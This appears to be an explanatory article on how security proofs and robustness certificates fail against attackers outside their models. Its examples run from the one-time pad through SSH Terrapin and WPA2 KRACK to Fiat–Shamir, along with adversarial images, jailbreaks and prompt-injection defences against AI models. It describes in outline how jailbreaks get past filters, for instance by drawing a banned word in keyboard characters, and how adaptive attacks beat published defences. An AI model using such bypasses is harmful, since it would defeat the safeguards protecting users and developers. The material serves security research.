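# Security proofs, robustness certificates and the attacks they leave out: from cryptography to multimodal AI jailbreaks

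## What a security proof or robustness certificate promises

A security proof is a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, no attacker of a stated kind can break a system. Cryptographers have regularly used such proofs since the 1980s. In machine learning, a robustness certificate is a similar proof, computed for one input, that a model's decision stays the same for every change to that input within a stated limit. Both depend on a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do, what they can see and what they are trying to achieve. The guarantee covers only attackers who fit that description, so any other attacker may or may not succeed.

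Attackers have repeatedly broken systems that were proven secure, often without contradicting the proof. Researchers now compute robustness certificates for AI models that process text and images together, and attackers can likewise break these models without contradicting the certificates.

### The five parts of a guarantee

A *Technical Perspective* in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* divides provable security into a security model, a computational assumption and a proof. A slightly finer division works for machine learning as well:

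1. **The system as modelled.** This is the mathematical object the proof is about, and it is always simpler than the machine that actually runs.
2. **What the attacker may do.** Some models allow only listening. Others let the attacker alter messages, submit inputs or change an image up to a limit.
3. **What the attacker may see.** This could be encrypted messages, error reports, a model's answers or its full internals.
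4. **The property protected.** Examples are the secrecy of a message and an unchanged label on an image.
5. **The assumptions, and any probability of error.** The proof takes some things as given, and it may allow a small chance of failure even when they are all true.

It is hard to state a security property correctly. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls a 1976 talk about a large project to prove an operating-system kernel secure. The speaker wrote a formula on the blackboard that he said captured the idea that the system leaks no data, and he hoped to have the proof in two years. Lipton went to the board and proved that every function satisfies the formula, so the planned proof would have established nothing about the kernel.

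### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a good first case because its proof is short and doesn't depend on how fast computers can get. Claude Shannon worked out the general theory of such ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

In the model, a sender and a receiver share a key, which is a secret string of random bits as long as the message. The sender encrypts the message by comparing it with the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. This operation is called exclusive-or (XOR). The receiver applies XOR to the encrypted text (the ciphertext) and the key to recover the message. With the message 0001 and the key 1011, the ciphertext is 1010.

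The attacker can only listen, but has unlimited computing power. They may see one ciphertext and know the method, but not the key. The proof guarantees that seeing the ciphertext gives the attacker no more reason than before to favour one message over another. The guarantee assumes that the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused. The probability of error is zero.

In a four-bit example of the proof, an eavesdropper sees the ciphertext 1010. For each of the sixteen possible messages, exactly one key would have produced 1010. All sixteen keys were equally likely, so the ciphertext gives the eavesdropper no information about which message was sent, however fast their computer is. The same holds for a message of n bits, because every message leads to a given ciphertext with the same probability, 1 in 2ⁿ.

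Now suppose the attacker can also alter the ciphertext, and the four bits encode the amount of a payment, so that 0001 means 1. The attacker flips the first bit of the ciphertext, changing 1010 to 0010, and passes it on. The receiver applies the key 1011 and gets 1001, so a payment of 1 has become a payment of 9. The attacker still knows neither the key nor the original amount. The theorem remains true because it covers only secrecy against listeners, not changes to the message.

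The proof also doesn't guarantee that a message's length stays secret, because it compares only messages of equal length. A ciphertext is as long as its message, so if the sender encrypts either "yes" or "no", an eavesdropper can tell which by counting the characters.

If the sender reuses the key to encrypt a second message, 0100, the ciphertext is 1111. The XOR of the two ciphertexts is 0101, which is also the XOR of the two messages because the key cancels out. Anyone who can guess one message can then read the other.

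### Proof by reduction

Few people can exchange a fresh random key as long as everything they will ever send, so practical encryption reuses short keys. To show that such a system is secure, cryptographers use a different kind of argument, the proof by reduction. The proof supposes that someone has an efficient attack on the system, then shows how to use that attack to build an efficient program for solving a well-known mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If no such program exists, neither does the attack.

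These proofs assume that some problem is hard. Damgård points out in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* that nobody knows how to prove that any concrete problem is hard in the sense the proofs need. He therefore prefers the term "security reduction" to "provable security", a phrase that cryptographers have long argued over.

He also warns that reductions differ in strength. Suppose an attack that takes T steps yields a solution to the hard problem in f(T) steps, and the best known way to solve the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps. If f(T) is about T, an attacker needs either about 2⁸⁰ steps or a new method for solving the problem. If f(T) is T², the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes. Damgård still thinks a loose reduction like the second is worth having. It doesn't help a designer choose key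 lengths, but it does rule out shortcuts that avoid the hard problem, and in his experience design errors usually create such shortcuts.

A weak security guarantee is that an attacker cannot recover the whole message. Semantic security, the usual modern guarantee, is that an efficient attacker cannot learn even one bit of information about it. One bit can be enough to help an attacker. Lipton found that a 1979 protocol for playing poker over a communication line preserved a single yes-or-no property of the number standing for each card, which let the dealer control who got the aces.

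A security proof assumes limits on what the attacker can see. The *Technical Perspective* gives the example of ElGamal, a widely studied encryption scheme with a proof of semantic security against attackers who have only the public key, which anyone may know. The proof no longer applies if the attacker learns more than that, for instance from timing or power use.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and distance

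In machine learning the classic threat is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model changes its answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) formally defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example for a model f if its distance from the original input x is at most some small number ε and f(x′) differs from f(x). In the paper's first illustration, faint noise on a picture of a panda leads a classifier to label it a gibbon. Another illustration shows a visible but unremarkable change, a few stickers on a stop sign that any driver would still recognise.

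Adversarial examples also work on vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, so that a model's internal representation of it resembled that of an edible oyster mushroom. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, then recommended it as safe to eat. Grok broke no rule, because it had mistaken the mushroom for an edible one.

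A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user. Researchers have built some jailbreaks by perturbing images, but many are ordinary prose that a person wrote by trial and error. Robustness certificates are hard to apply to these prompts, because a certificate has to measure change from a reference input, and the prompts are not small changes to any input.

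Three measures of change recur in this literature. An image, to a computer, is a long list of numbers, and an attacker changes some of them:

- **L2 distance** is the straight-line size of the change: square each individual change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- **L-infinity distance** is the largest change to any single number.
- **L0 distance** is how many numbers changed at all.

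A limit on an attacker's changes that looks strict in one measure of distance may be loose in another. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker shifts every number by 8/255, the L-infinity distance is only about 0.03, while the L2 distance is about 12 and the L0 distance is 150,528. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, the L0 distance is 3 and the L2 distance is about 1.7, but the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible.

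The first of those changes is the largest that Zhang and colleagues allowed in their main experiments. When they halved that limit, their attempts to pass one celebrity off as a specific other celebrity almost never worked, but they could still make most of the models they tested reverse their preference between two smartwatches. The distance below which an image is safe therefore depends on what the attacker wants.

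None of these measures tracks meaning, either. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an attack in which a chatbot refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the word appears as a drawing made of keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing to a human reader, even though they have little in common character by character.

Once a distance measure is chosen, a robustness certificate for a classifier f is the claim that f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within distance r of a reference input x. This means that no adversarial example exists within that radius. The modelled system is f, and the certified property is that its decision does not change. The attacker may change x by up to r and may see everything, including the model's internals, because the claim covers every input within the radius however the attacker found it. The assumptions and error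 depend on the method. The most common method, randomized smoothing, decides by a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input and has a small probability of error.

A decision may stay unchanged and still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers too often describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which suggests that the reference input is clean. Strictly, a certificate is a bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. If an attacker has already altered the reference input to get a wrong label, the certificate guarantees that the wrong label will stay the same within that bound.

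### Why researchers wanted certificates

Most defences in machine learning are empirical, meaning that their designers test them against known attacks and report how few succeed. Zhang and colleagues describe how later attacks broke many such defences for images. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and co-authors bypassed seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Tramèr and co-authors then broke all thirteen of the newer defences they attacked.

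The same pattern has appeared with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority of those defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

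Such tests only sample attackers, and the next attacker may do something outside the sample. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where the formal definitions cover all possible attackers within a limit on computing power. Certificates offer a similar kind of claim for machine learning, because they cover every attack within the radius, including those nobody has thought of yet.

According to Jacques Stern, the people who wrote encryption standards worked by trial and error for several years and didn't accept that this was inadequate until the late 1990s. One of the attacks that changed their minds, which Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998, relied only on the error messages a server returned for badly formatted ciphertexts.

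A robustness certificate supports only a narrow claim. Zhang and colleagues note that the radii certified by randomized smoothing are typically smaller than changes people already cannot see. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds that certification is best suited to single components, such as the part of a model that processes images, and that current guarantees largely exclude attacks on how a whole model follows instructions.

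### Three ways a guarantee fails

Sometimes the proof contains an error. *Provably insecure group authentication* (2020) examines a scheme that lets members of a group prove their membership to one another. Its designer had stated a theorem that the scheme was secure, but the supposed proof showed only that an outsider cannot forge certain values, and a simple attack works without forging them.

Sometimes a proof is correct but an assumption it relies on is false. Cryptographers once built systems on knapsack problems, which they assumed were hard but which turned out to be much easier than they had thought. A large enough quantum computer would also make factoring much easier.

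Sometimes the attacker acts outside the model, like the one who flipped a bit of the pad. Attackers often do this by working below the level the proof describes. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), five AI models together broke 14 cryptographic schemes at full strength, none of which had a known practical attack. Only two of the 14 had a flaw in the design, while two had faults in the written specification and ten had bugs in the reference code. A proof about the design does not cover bugs in the code, such as a routine in one scheme that filled part of the public key with zeros.

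What follows is mainly about attackers outside the model and borderline cases that could also be called false assumptions. For example, when a sender reuses a one-time pad, one can say that the assumption of a fresh key was false, or that the attacker saw two ciphertexts where the model allowed one. A workable rule is to call the failure a false assumption if the designers stated the condition that failed, and to say the attacker was outside the model if they never stated it.

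Experts can disagree about why a scheme with a security proof was broken. In 2007 four cryptographers published a protocol whose security depended on a new problem being hard. They supported this assumption with a proof that the problem is hard for "generic" attackers, who can use only a few basic operations and cannot exploit the particular structure of the numbers involved. Two years later another team broke the protocol. Lipton thought the attack had used operations outside this model. One of the protocol's designers replied under his post that the attack was generic and that the proof of hardness had contained a bug. Lipton accepted the correction. By then the designers had repaired the assumption, the protocol and the proof.

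## Network protocols broken after they were proven secure

Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to remote computers, often with full control over them, and WPA2 protects traffic on Wi-Fi networks. Cryptographers published security proofs for the core of both protocols, and other researchers later broke both. The attacks worked because real devices did things that the models behind the proofs left out, and none of them depended on a mathematical error in a proof.

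### The 2002 proof for SSH

SSH sends data in packets, each made up of a four-byte length field, a one-byte padding length, the data and at least four bytes of random padding. The sender encrypts the whole packet. Encrypting the length field makes it harder for an eavesdropper to see where one packet ends and the next begins. The sender also attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. If the tag doesn't match, the receiver closes the connection. A MAC would have stopped the attacker who changed a payment from 1 to 9 by flipping a bit of a message encrypted with the one-time pad.

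In 2002 SSH mostly encrypted with cipher block chaining (CBC). A block cipher scrambles blocks of a fixed size, 16 bytes in the case of the AES cipher. Before scrambling each block, the sender combines it by XOR with the previous block of ciphertext:

cᵢ = F(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ pᵢ)

Here p is a block of the original message (the plaintext), c is a block of ciphertext, F is the cipher under the secret key and ⊕ is XOR. The receiver undoes the cipher and applies the same XOR, so pᵢ = F⁻¹(cᵢ) ⊕ cᵢ₋₁. The first block of a packet has no block before it, so SSH used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet as the starting value.

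Early in 2002 Wei Dai pointed out a weakness in this choice. An attacker can see the starting value before the sender uses it. If the attacker can also influence what the sender encrypts, they can work out which of two chosen messages a packet contains. That breaks semantic security, although it would rarely help anyone read a real session.

In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) proposed several small changes to SSH and proved that the modified versions keep messages private and unaltered. The proofs cover chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker may send the receiver altered ciphertexts and watch the response. Three of the modified versions kept CBC. One of these drew a fresh random starting value for every packet, and the other two hid the starting value from the attacker. A fourth version used counter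 mode, in which the sender XORs the data with a stream of pseudorandom bits that the cipher generates from a running counter.

In the model, the receiver takes in one complete ciphertext, decrypts it, checks the MAC and returns either the message or an error symbol. There is only one error symbol, and after the first error the receiver returns nothing else, to represent a closed connection. The model does not include the length field.

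### Recovering plaintext from the receiver's reactions

A real SSH receiver cannot wait for a complete packet before decrypting, because the packet's length field is encrypted. It decrypts the first block on arrival, reads the length and waits for that much data before it checks the MAC.

Albrecht, Paterson and Watson (2009), in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, showed how to exploit this. An attacker who has recorded a block of ciphertext containing part of a password sends it to the receiver as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends meaningless data a block at a time until the receiver has enough to check the MAC, finds it wrong and closes the connection. The amount of data the receiver accepted reveals the length, and therefore 32 bits of the decrypted block.

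The attacker still has to convert these bits into bits of the password, because the receiver combined the recorded block with a different preceding block. Call the recorded block c\*, the block that originally preceded it a, and the block that preceded it this time b. The original plaintext was F⁻¹(c\*) ⊕ a, but the receiver computed F⁻¹(c\*) ⊕ b. The two differ by a ⊕ b, which the attacker can compute because it saw both a and b on the network.

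Against a receiver that did no other checks, the attack would always succeed and would take about 2²⁷ blocks (134 million) on average. But OpenSSH, then by far the most common SSH software, rejected any length below 5 bytes or above 2¹⁸, and then any that didn't fit a whole number of cipher blocks. A random 32-bit number passes the range check only if its first 14 bits are zero, which happens about once in 2¹⁴ (16,384) attempts. OpenSSH reacted differently to the two kinds of bad length, so an attacker could tell when a block had passed the range check and would then know 14 bits of plaintext. With a 16-byte block cipher, about one attempt in 2¹⁸ (262,144) passed both checks, and the attacker could then recover all 32 bits by counting data.

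The attack has a 2⁻¹⁴ chance of recovering 14 bits, the same as guessing them, but the attacker finds out whether the attempt worked, which someone guessing a password's bits does not. For 32 bits, the attack is also far more likely to succeed than a guess, which has a 2⁻³² chance.

Each failed attempt ends the connection, so the attack is practical only against a secret that is sent repeatedly in the same position, such as a login password. Against such a secret, an attacker who carefully chose when to inject the block could recover 32 bits within 16,400 connections. Some client programs reconnect automatically after an error, as the SSH standard recommends.

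Albrecht and colleagues tested the attack on a local virtual network. To save time, they first altered the server so that about one attempt in four passed the range check, and on that server they reliably recovered 32 bits. On the unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never saw the 32-bit attack succeed in the time they had. The 2⁻¹⁸ figure therefore comes from calculation, although tests on the altered server confirmed the steps after the range check.

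The standard CBC version of SSH was not among the versions proven secure. But the attack would also have worked on the proven version with random starting values, if a programmer had added that version to OpenSSH in the obvious way. It would have worked better there, because the attacker could choose the starting value and tell two chosen messages apart with certainty. The other three proven versions resisted the attack, but Albrecht and colleagues added that this did not prove them secure against attackers who can observe errors.

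In the first section's terms, this failure came partly from a false assumption and partly from an attacker outside the model. Bellare and colleagues knew that decryption could fail in several ways, and they used a single error symbol so that the attacker could not tell the failures apart. In OpenSSH, the attacker could tell them apart. The model also did not cover a receiver that uses what it has just decrypted to determine how much more data to read, or an attacker who delivers a ciphertext in pieces.

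Some obvious repairs would not have helped. If OpenSSH had dropped its length checks, or moved them after the MAC check, the attack would have succeeded every time. Computing the MAC over the ciphertext instead of the plaintext has a general proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, but it would not have stopped this attack either if the length had stayed encrypted.

### Repairing the model

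OpenSSH's developers first made the two length errors look alike, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. Version 5.2 added further protection and made counter mode the preferred choice.

The theory took longer to repair. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010), Paterson and Watson modelled a receiver that stores incoming data until it has enough to decrypt, and proved SSH in counter mode secure in that model. They wrote that the 2009 attacks "partially" invalidated the 2002 analysis. In 2012 Boldyreva and co-authors generalised the approach to other encryption schemes whose ciphertexts arrive in fragments.

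By then SSH software offered several newer kinds of encryption that nobody had analysed in such a model. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues worked out from OpenSSH's source code exactly what three of them did. The three were ChaCha20-Poly1305, a fast cipher with a built-in MAC that had become OpenSSH's default the year before; encrypt-then-MAC, which computes the MAC over the ciphertext and leaves the length unencrypted; and AES-GCM, which combines AES with its own integrity check. The researchers corrected the 2012 model, extended it to cover integrity as well as secrecy, and proved all three secure in it.

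The same team found a way around OpenSSH's 2009 repair. An attacker could learn something about the length by timing the server's MAC computation, though no longer by counting data. The new attack recovered a little plaintext with low probability and required data to reach the server quickly. In a scan in late 2015, the researchers found about 20,000 OpenSSH servers exposed to the new attack. Another 130,980 were still open to the original attack, six years after its publication, and 886,449 servers running a smaller program called Dropbear were open to a variant of it. OpenSSH's developers addressed the timing attack in August 2016, although Albrecht and colleagues had warned that removing the last timing differences would be delicate.

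### Terrapin

In his talk *SSH*, OpenSSH developer Damien Miller lists the 2016 paper among the analyses that had reassured people about the protocol. His next slide begins, "So we all thought it was safe", and introduces an attack on two of the three kinds of encryption in the 2016 proofs. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023) had reported the attack in *Terrapin Attack*.

An SSH connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on algorithms and keys. The handshake messages are unencrypted, and the server proves its identity by signing a summary of them. Once both sides have the keys, they switch to encrypted packets, which form the secure channel. Each side counts the packets it has sent and received, starting from zero at the first handshake message. The two sides never send these counts, but they use them to compute the MAC for each encrypted packet, so if an attacker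 deletes, repeats or reorders packets, the counts stop matching and the MAC check fails.

Two features of the design undermined this protection. The server's signature covers a fixed list of handshake messages rather than everything that was sent, and the counters keep running when encryption starts. SSH also has an "ignore" message, which every program must accept and discard at any time. Its purpose is to disguise traffic patterns. An attacker positioned between client and server can insert one during the handshake. The signature remains valid, but the client's count is now one too high. If the attacker then removes the server's first encrypted packet, the counts agree again:

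| Message from the server's side | Server's count | Client's count |
|---|---|---|
| List of algorithms | 0 | 0 |
| "Ignore" message inserted by the attacker | none | 1 |
| Key exchange reply | 1 | 2 |
| Switch to the new keys | 2 | 3 |
| First encrypted packet, removed by the attacker | 3 | never arrives |
| Second encrypted packet | 4 | 4 |

The attacker deletes an encrypted packet without breaking any encryption or learning a key, and neither side notices. Preventing undetected deletions is one of the main purposes of a secure channel.

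The practical damage depends on which packet the attacker deletes. The client and server need most of the early packets, and the connection stalls if those are removed. But the attacker can delete an optional message in which the server announces extra features. Without it, a client may log in with a weaker signature algorithm, or leave off a protection that OpenSSH had just introduced to hide the timing of a user's keystrokes. Miller calls the attack cryptographically interesting but of limited practical impact.

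That seems right for OpenSSH. The attack was much worse for AsyncSSH, a Python library that wrongly accepted some messages during the handshake that should only come after it. Bäumer and colleagues combined this bug with their attack to log a victim into the attacker's account on the same server. The attacker could then read everything the victim typed.

How well Terrapin works also depends on the encryption. It always succeeds against ChaCha20-Poly1305 if the attacker knows the length of the packet to remove. The success rate against CBC with encrypt-then-MAC ranged from 0.03% to 84% in 10,000 trials, depending on the software and the variant of the attack. Counter mode with encrypt-then-MAC is also affected, but every later packet decrypts to gibberish, which soon ends the connection.

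SSH's original design, which computes the MAC over the plaintext, resists the attack, although cryptographers generally consider it weaker. AES-GCM also resists it because it departs from the SSH standard by keeping a separate counter that the handshake cannot affect.

In October 2023 Bäumer and colleagues scanned the internet and found 15.2 million SSH servers. Of these, 71.6% supported an affected encryption mode and 63.2% listed one as their first choice. The second figure only roughly indicates how many connections were exposed, because the client's order of preference decides which mode is used.

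### What the SSH proofs had assumed about counters

In the 2016 proofs, both counters start at zero when encryption begins, but in the connection above they are at three. Bäumer and colleagues note that readers could not easily have spotted this assumption, because the published paper left out the detailed descriptions of the algorithms. These appeared in a co-author's doctoral thesis in 2020. The 2002 proof contains the same assumption.

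In an undisturbed connection, it doesn't matter whether the counter starts at zero or three. The proofs require only that both sides start from the same number and that the attacker can't control it. Starting at zero ensures both conditions, but neither is guaranteed when the counter carries over from an unprotected handshake.

Other researchers had analysed the handshake separately from the encrypted channel. Cadé and Blanchet came close to the problem in 2012, when they used a program called CryptoVerif to check proofs about SSH. CryptoVerif could not represent a changing counter, so their model let the attacker supply the packet numbers. They proved that the server was authenticated and the session key stayed secret, but did not consider whether packets could go missing.

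In 2015 Cédric Fournet had also warned of a similar attack on a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. He thought the attack would probably fail in practice, but the designers restored a rule, which SSH lacked, that resets the counters whenever new keys come into use.

### Changing SSH to fit its proofs

Developers responded to Terrapin by changing SSH to match the model, which theorists had revised after the 2009 attack to match SSH. Under OpenSSH's repair, "strict key exchange", each side resets its counters to zero when the new keys take effect, and closes the connection if any unnecessary message arrives during the first handshake. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk stated in their slides for a 2024 conference presentation of *Terrapin Attack* that the earlier proofs hold once this repair is in place.

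Bäumer and colleagues had also suggested that both sides authenticate the full record of the handshake. This would be harder to add, because messages from the two sides can cross on the network, so each side may record them in a different order. Miller accepts that strict key exchange gives a weaker guarantee. Some programs might still miss extra data added to the end of a legitimate handshake message, which a check of the full record would catch.

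The repair, strict key exchange, spread quickly. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 software makers the researchers had warned had released a patch, and later that year about 11 million servers offered strict key exchange. It takes effect only if the client supports it too. Miller (2025) proposed it as an internet standard in the draft *SSH Strict KEX extension*.

The proofs also assume that programmers follow the new rules. *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) tested ten SSH servers by sending them sequences of messages and reconstructing the rules each one followed. Seven violated the strict key exchange specification, and the researchers also found two critical vulnerabilities.

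### WPA2 and the key installed twice

In *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalls recommending WPA2 with AES encryption at his doctoral defence in July 2016. Someone asked whether he was sure it was secure. He thought so, because it had a security proof and nobody had found an attack in 14 years. The following year, he and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack (KRACK) against WPA2.

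WPA2 has two main parts. A four-message handshake lets a device and a Wi-Fi access point confirm that they share a long-term secret, usually derived from the network's password, and agree on a fresh session key. An encryption protocol then uses that key to protect the data. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) point out in *Release the Kraken* that both parts had security proofs.

The encryption works much like the one-time pad. The device computes a stream of pseudorandom bits from the session key and a packet number, then XORs the data with it. The packet number goes up by one with each packet, so no two packets share a stream. If a number repeats under the same key, the device encrypts two packets with the same stream, which is as dangerous as reusing a one-time pad.

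Radio links lose messages, so the handshake allows for repeats. When the device receives the third message, it replies with the fourth, installs the session key and starts sending data. If the fourth message never arrives, the access point sends the third again. In KRACK, an attacker between the device and the access point holds back the fourth message. The device then receives the third message again and reinstalls the same key, which resets its packet number. Its next packets reuse earlier packet numbers and therefore the same keystreams.

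This lets the attacker decrypt some packets. The device also resets the counter it uses to recognise old packets, so the attacker can replay earlier traffic to it. With TKIP and GCMP, two other Wi-Fi encryption protocols, a repeated number also lets the attacker work out the key for authenticating packets and forge new ones. The flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so some variant of the attack affected every implementation of WPA2.

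The proof of the handshake was still correct after KRACK. It shows that the two sides know the shared secret and that the session key stays private between them. Both remain true during a KRACK attack, since the device and the access point are genuine and the attacker never learns the session key. The proof doesn't cover what the device does with the key afterwards, including how many times the device installs it.

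The proof of the encryption also still holds, because it applies only if no packet number repeats under the same key. Vanhoef and Piessens attribute the failure to the way the handshake and the encryption interacted. The encryption required each key to be put into use only once, with fresh counters, but the handshake did not guarantee this.

### Repairing WPA2

The standard's editors added a countermeasure, and Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed it a year later. Besides the session key, every Wi-Fi device holds a group key, which all devices on the network share for messages addressed to all of them. A device can receive a group key through the handshake or in a message it gets when it wakes from a power-saving mode. The researchers combined these two routes to make a device install a new group key and then reinstall the old one with its counter reset.

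Vanhoef and Piessens also searched the rest of the standard for places where a device receives or installs a key. They found two more vulnerable handshakes, one for connecting quickly and one for linking two devices directly, for instance to stream video to a television. They also found faulty patches. Some access points accepted a replayed copy of the fourth handshake message, which let an attacker trigger a key reinstallation without being positioned between the two sides. They concluded that preventing reinstallation was harder than expected, and that a formal model of the Wi-Fi standard would help.

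In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger modelled the handshakes, the power-saving mode and the encryption together, in enough detail to reproduce the KRACK attack. They proved that the patched protocol gives the guarantees its designers intended.

### Unmodelled observations and unmodelled connections

In the SSH attacks of 2009 and 2016, the attacker used information that the proofs had not accounted for, such as how much data the receiver accepted or how long it took to respond. Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack, which used error messages, was of the same kind, as are attacks that infer secrets from a processor's timing. Terrapin and KRACK exploited the connection between a protocol's handshake and the encrypted traffic that follows it. In both, the attacker interfered with the handshake without breaking what its designers had proved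 about it, but the interference made the later traffic less secure.

When a security model omits something an attacker can observe, theorists can add it to the model, as Paterson and Watson did. But it is hard to know when the model includes everything an attacker can observe. For example, attackers could still measure time after OpenSSH's developers stopped them from counting data.

Connections between the parts of a protocol are easier to search for, because its specification lists the parts, but the search needs a large model. Bäumer and colleagues estimate that a computer-aided proof could have uncovered Terrapin only if it covered the handshake and the channel together, tracked the counters through both, included seemingly unimportant messages such as "ignore", and treated each kind of encryption separately.

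The alternative is to redesign the connection so that separate proofs for the handshake and the channel are enough. Resetting SSH's counters does this, because an attacker's changes to them during the handshake then can't carry over into the channel. Designers of AI systems that take both images and text face a similar choice when they have a certificate for each type of input but none for an attacker who changes both.

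## Proofs that assumed ideal hash functions, processors and detectors

The SSH and WPA2 attacks worked because the models behind the proofs left things out. A proof can also mislead when its model includes a component but assumes it works better than the real one does. Researchers have found such gaps in proofs that idealised hash functions, processors, networks and light detectors. In most of these cases the people who wrote the proofs had stated the assumption in print, so the cases also show how much stating an assumption helps.

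### Hash functions treated as random

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits, that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody should be able to work back from an output to an input. Proofs about hash functions are difficult because nobody has a formal definition that covers all the random-looking behaviour designers want from them.

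Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, proposed getting around this by replacing the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns fresh random bits for each new input and the same bits if that input is repeated. Everyone, including the attacker, can query the box, but nobody can look inside. A designer proves a protocol secure with the box, then replaces the box with a real hash function.

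Assuming an ideal hash function made provably secure schemes much more efficient. The simplest earlier encryption scheme with a conventional proof turned each bit of the message into a block of k bits, where k sets the level of security. With k at 1,000, a 1,000-bit message became a million bits, and the sender had to perform a slow public-key operation 1,000 times. For the same message, Bellare and Rogaway's scheme produced 2,000 bits and needed the slow operation once.

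They called the final swap "heuristic in nature" and pointed out that a real hash function differs from a random one because it has a short description. They also required the protocol to be "independent" of the hash function, but said they would not formalise what this meant.

*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) shows that a protocol can be secure with a random oracle but insecure when a real hash function replaces it. In its first, easy example, for any hash function f, the designer builds a protocol in which a participant who receives a message m queries the oracle on m and reveals a secret if the answer equals f(m). A random oracle almost never gives that answer, so the protocol is secure. If the designer then uses f in place of the oracle, the answer always equals f(m) and the participant always reveals the secret.

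That protocol was designed to fail with one particular f. The paper's main result is that finishing the design first and then picking the hash function at random from a large family does not help either. Write f_s for the function whose description is the string s, and look for an input x on which the hash function's output equals f_x(x), the result of running the function described by x on x itself. If the hash function is a random oracle with 256-bit answers, each guess has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of success, but if it is f_s, the input s always works, because the output on s is f_s(s). The argument needs only that the function accepts inputs as long as its own description.

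Canetti and colleagues used tasks of this kind to build signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. They acknowledged that the schemes were unnatural, and they did not claim that any scheme already in the literature had this defect. But their method could add it to practically any secure scheme.

The three disagreed about what this meant, so each wrote his own conclusion. Canetti thought the random oracle a bad abstraction. He added that it removes the usual benefit of a reduction, because someone who breaks the real version of a scheme has not necessarily solved the hard problem on which the proof relied. Goldreich accepted the method as a sanity check that rules out some bad designs, but at the time he advised against publishing such proofs because readers misunderstood them. Halevi found the result uncomfortable because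 the method seemed to work so well in practice. He still preferred standards with a random-oracle proof to standards without one.

### A false proof that passes every check

Computers often have to convince others that the result of a long calculation is correct without making them repeat it. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares this to a student who locks 100 homework answers in boxes before a professor picks ten boxes to open. A student with half the answers wrong would pass about once in 1,700 attempts. The student must commit to the answers before learning which ones the professor will check.

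The Fiat–Shamir transformation, introduced in 1986, removes the need for the professor. The prover hashes the locked answers, and the output determines which boxes to open. Anyone can later recompute the hash to confirm that the prover opened the right ones. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the transformation secure in the random oracle model. Cryptocurrency networks now rely on it to check slow computations done by outside machines they have no reason to trust.

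In the early 2000s, researchers contrived protocols for which the Fiat–Shamir transformation fails whatever hash function is used. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way", and programmers kept using Fiat–Shamir. In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency ether, asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review a draft announcement of a bounty for breaking any Fiat–Shamir proof system that used a certain hash function. Rothblum thought the wording was too loose, given the contrived examples, and was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers had never heard of them.

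He and two of those cryptographers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, went on to attack a practical type of proof system that uses the GKR protocol, named after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (Ron's brother Guy). A GKR proof supports statements such as "I know an input that makes this program print *correct*". They showed that a prover could produce a proof of that statement that passes every check the verifier makes, even though the program prints *incorrect* on the input in question. On a blockchain, the false statement could be that one person had sent another a million dollars.

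The attack works with any hash function, so switching to a better one does not prevent it. The attack also requires a suitable program, so the attacker needs some influence over which program the proof is about. Testing the program's outputs would not reveal the problem, because the malicious program can behave exactly like the honest version on every input.

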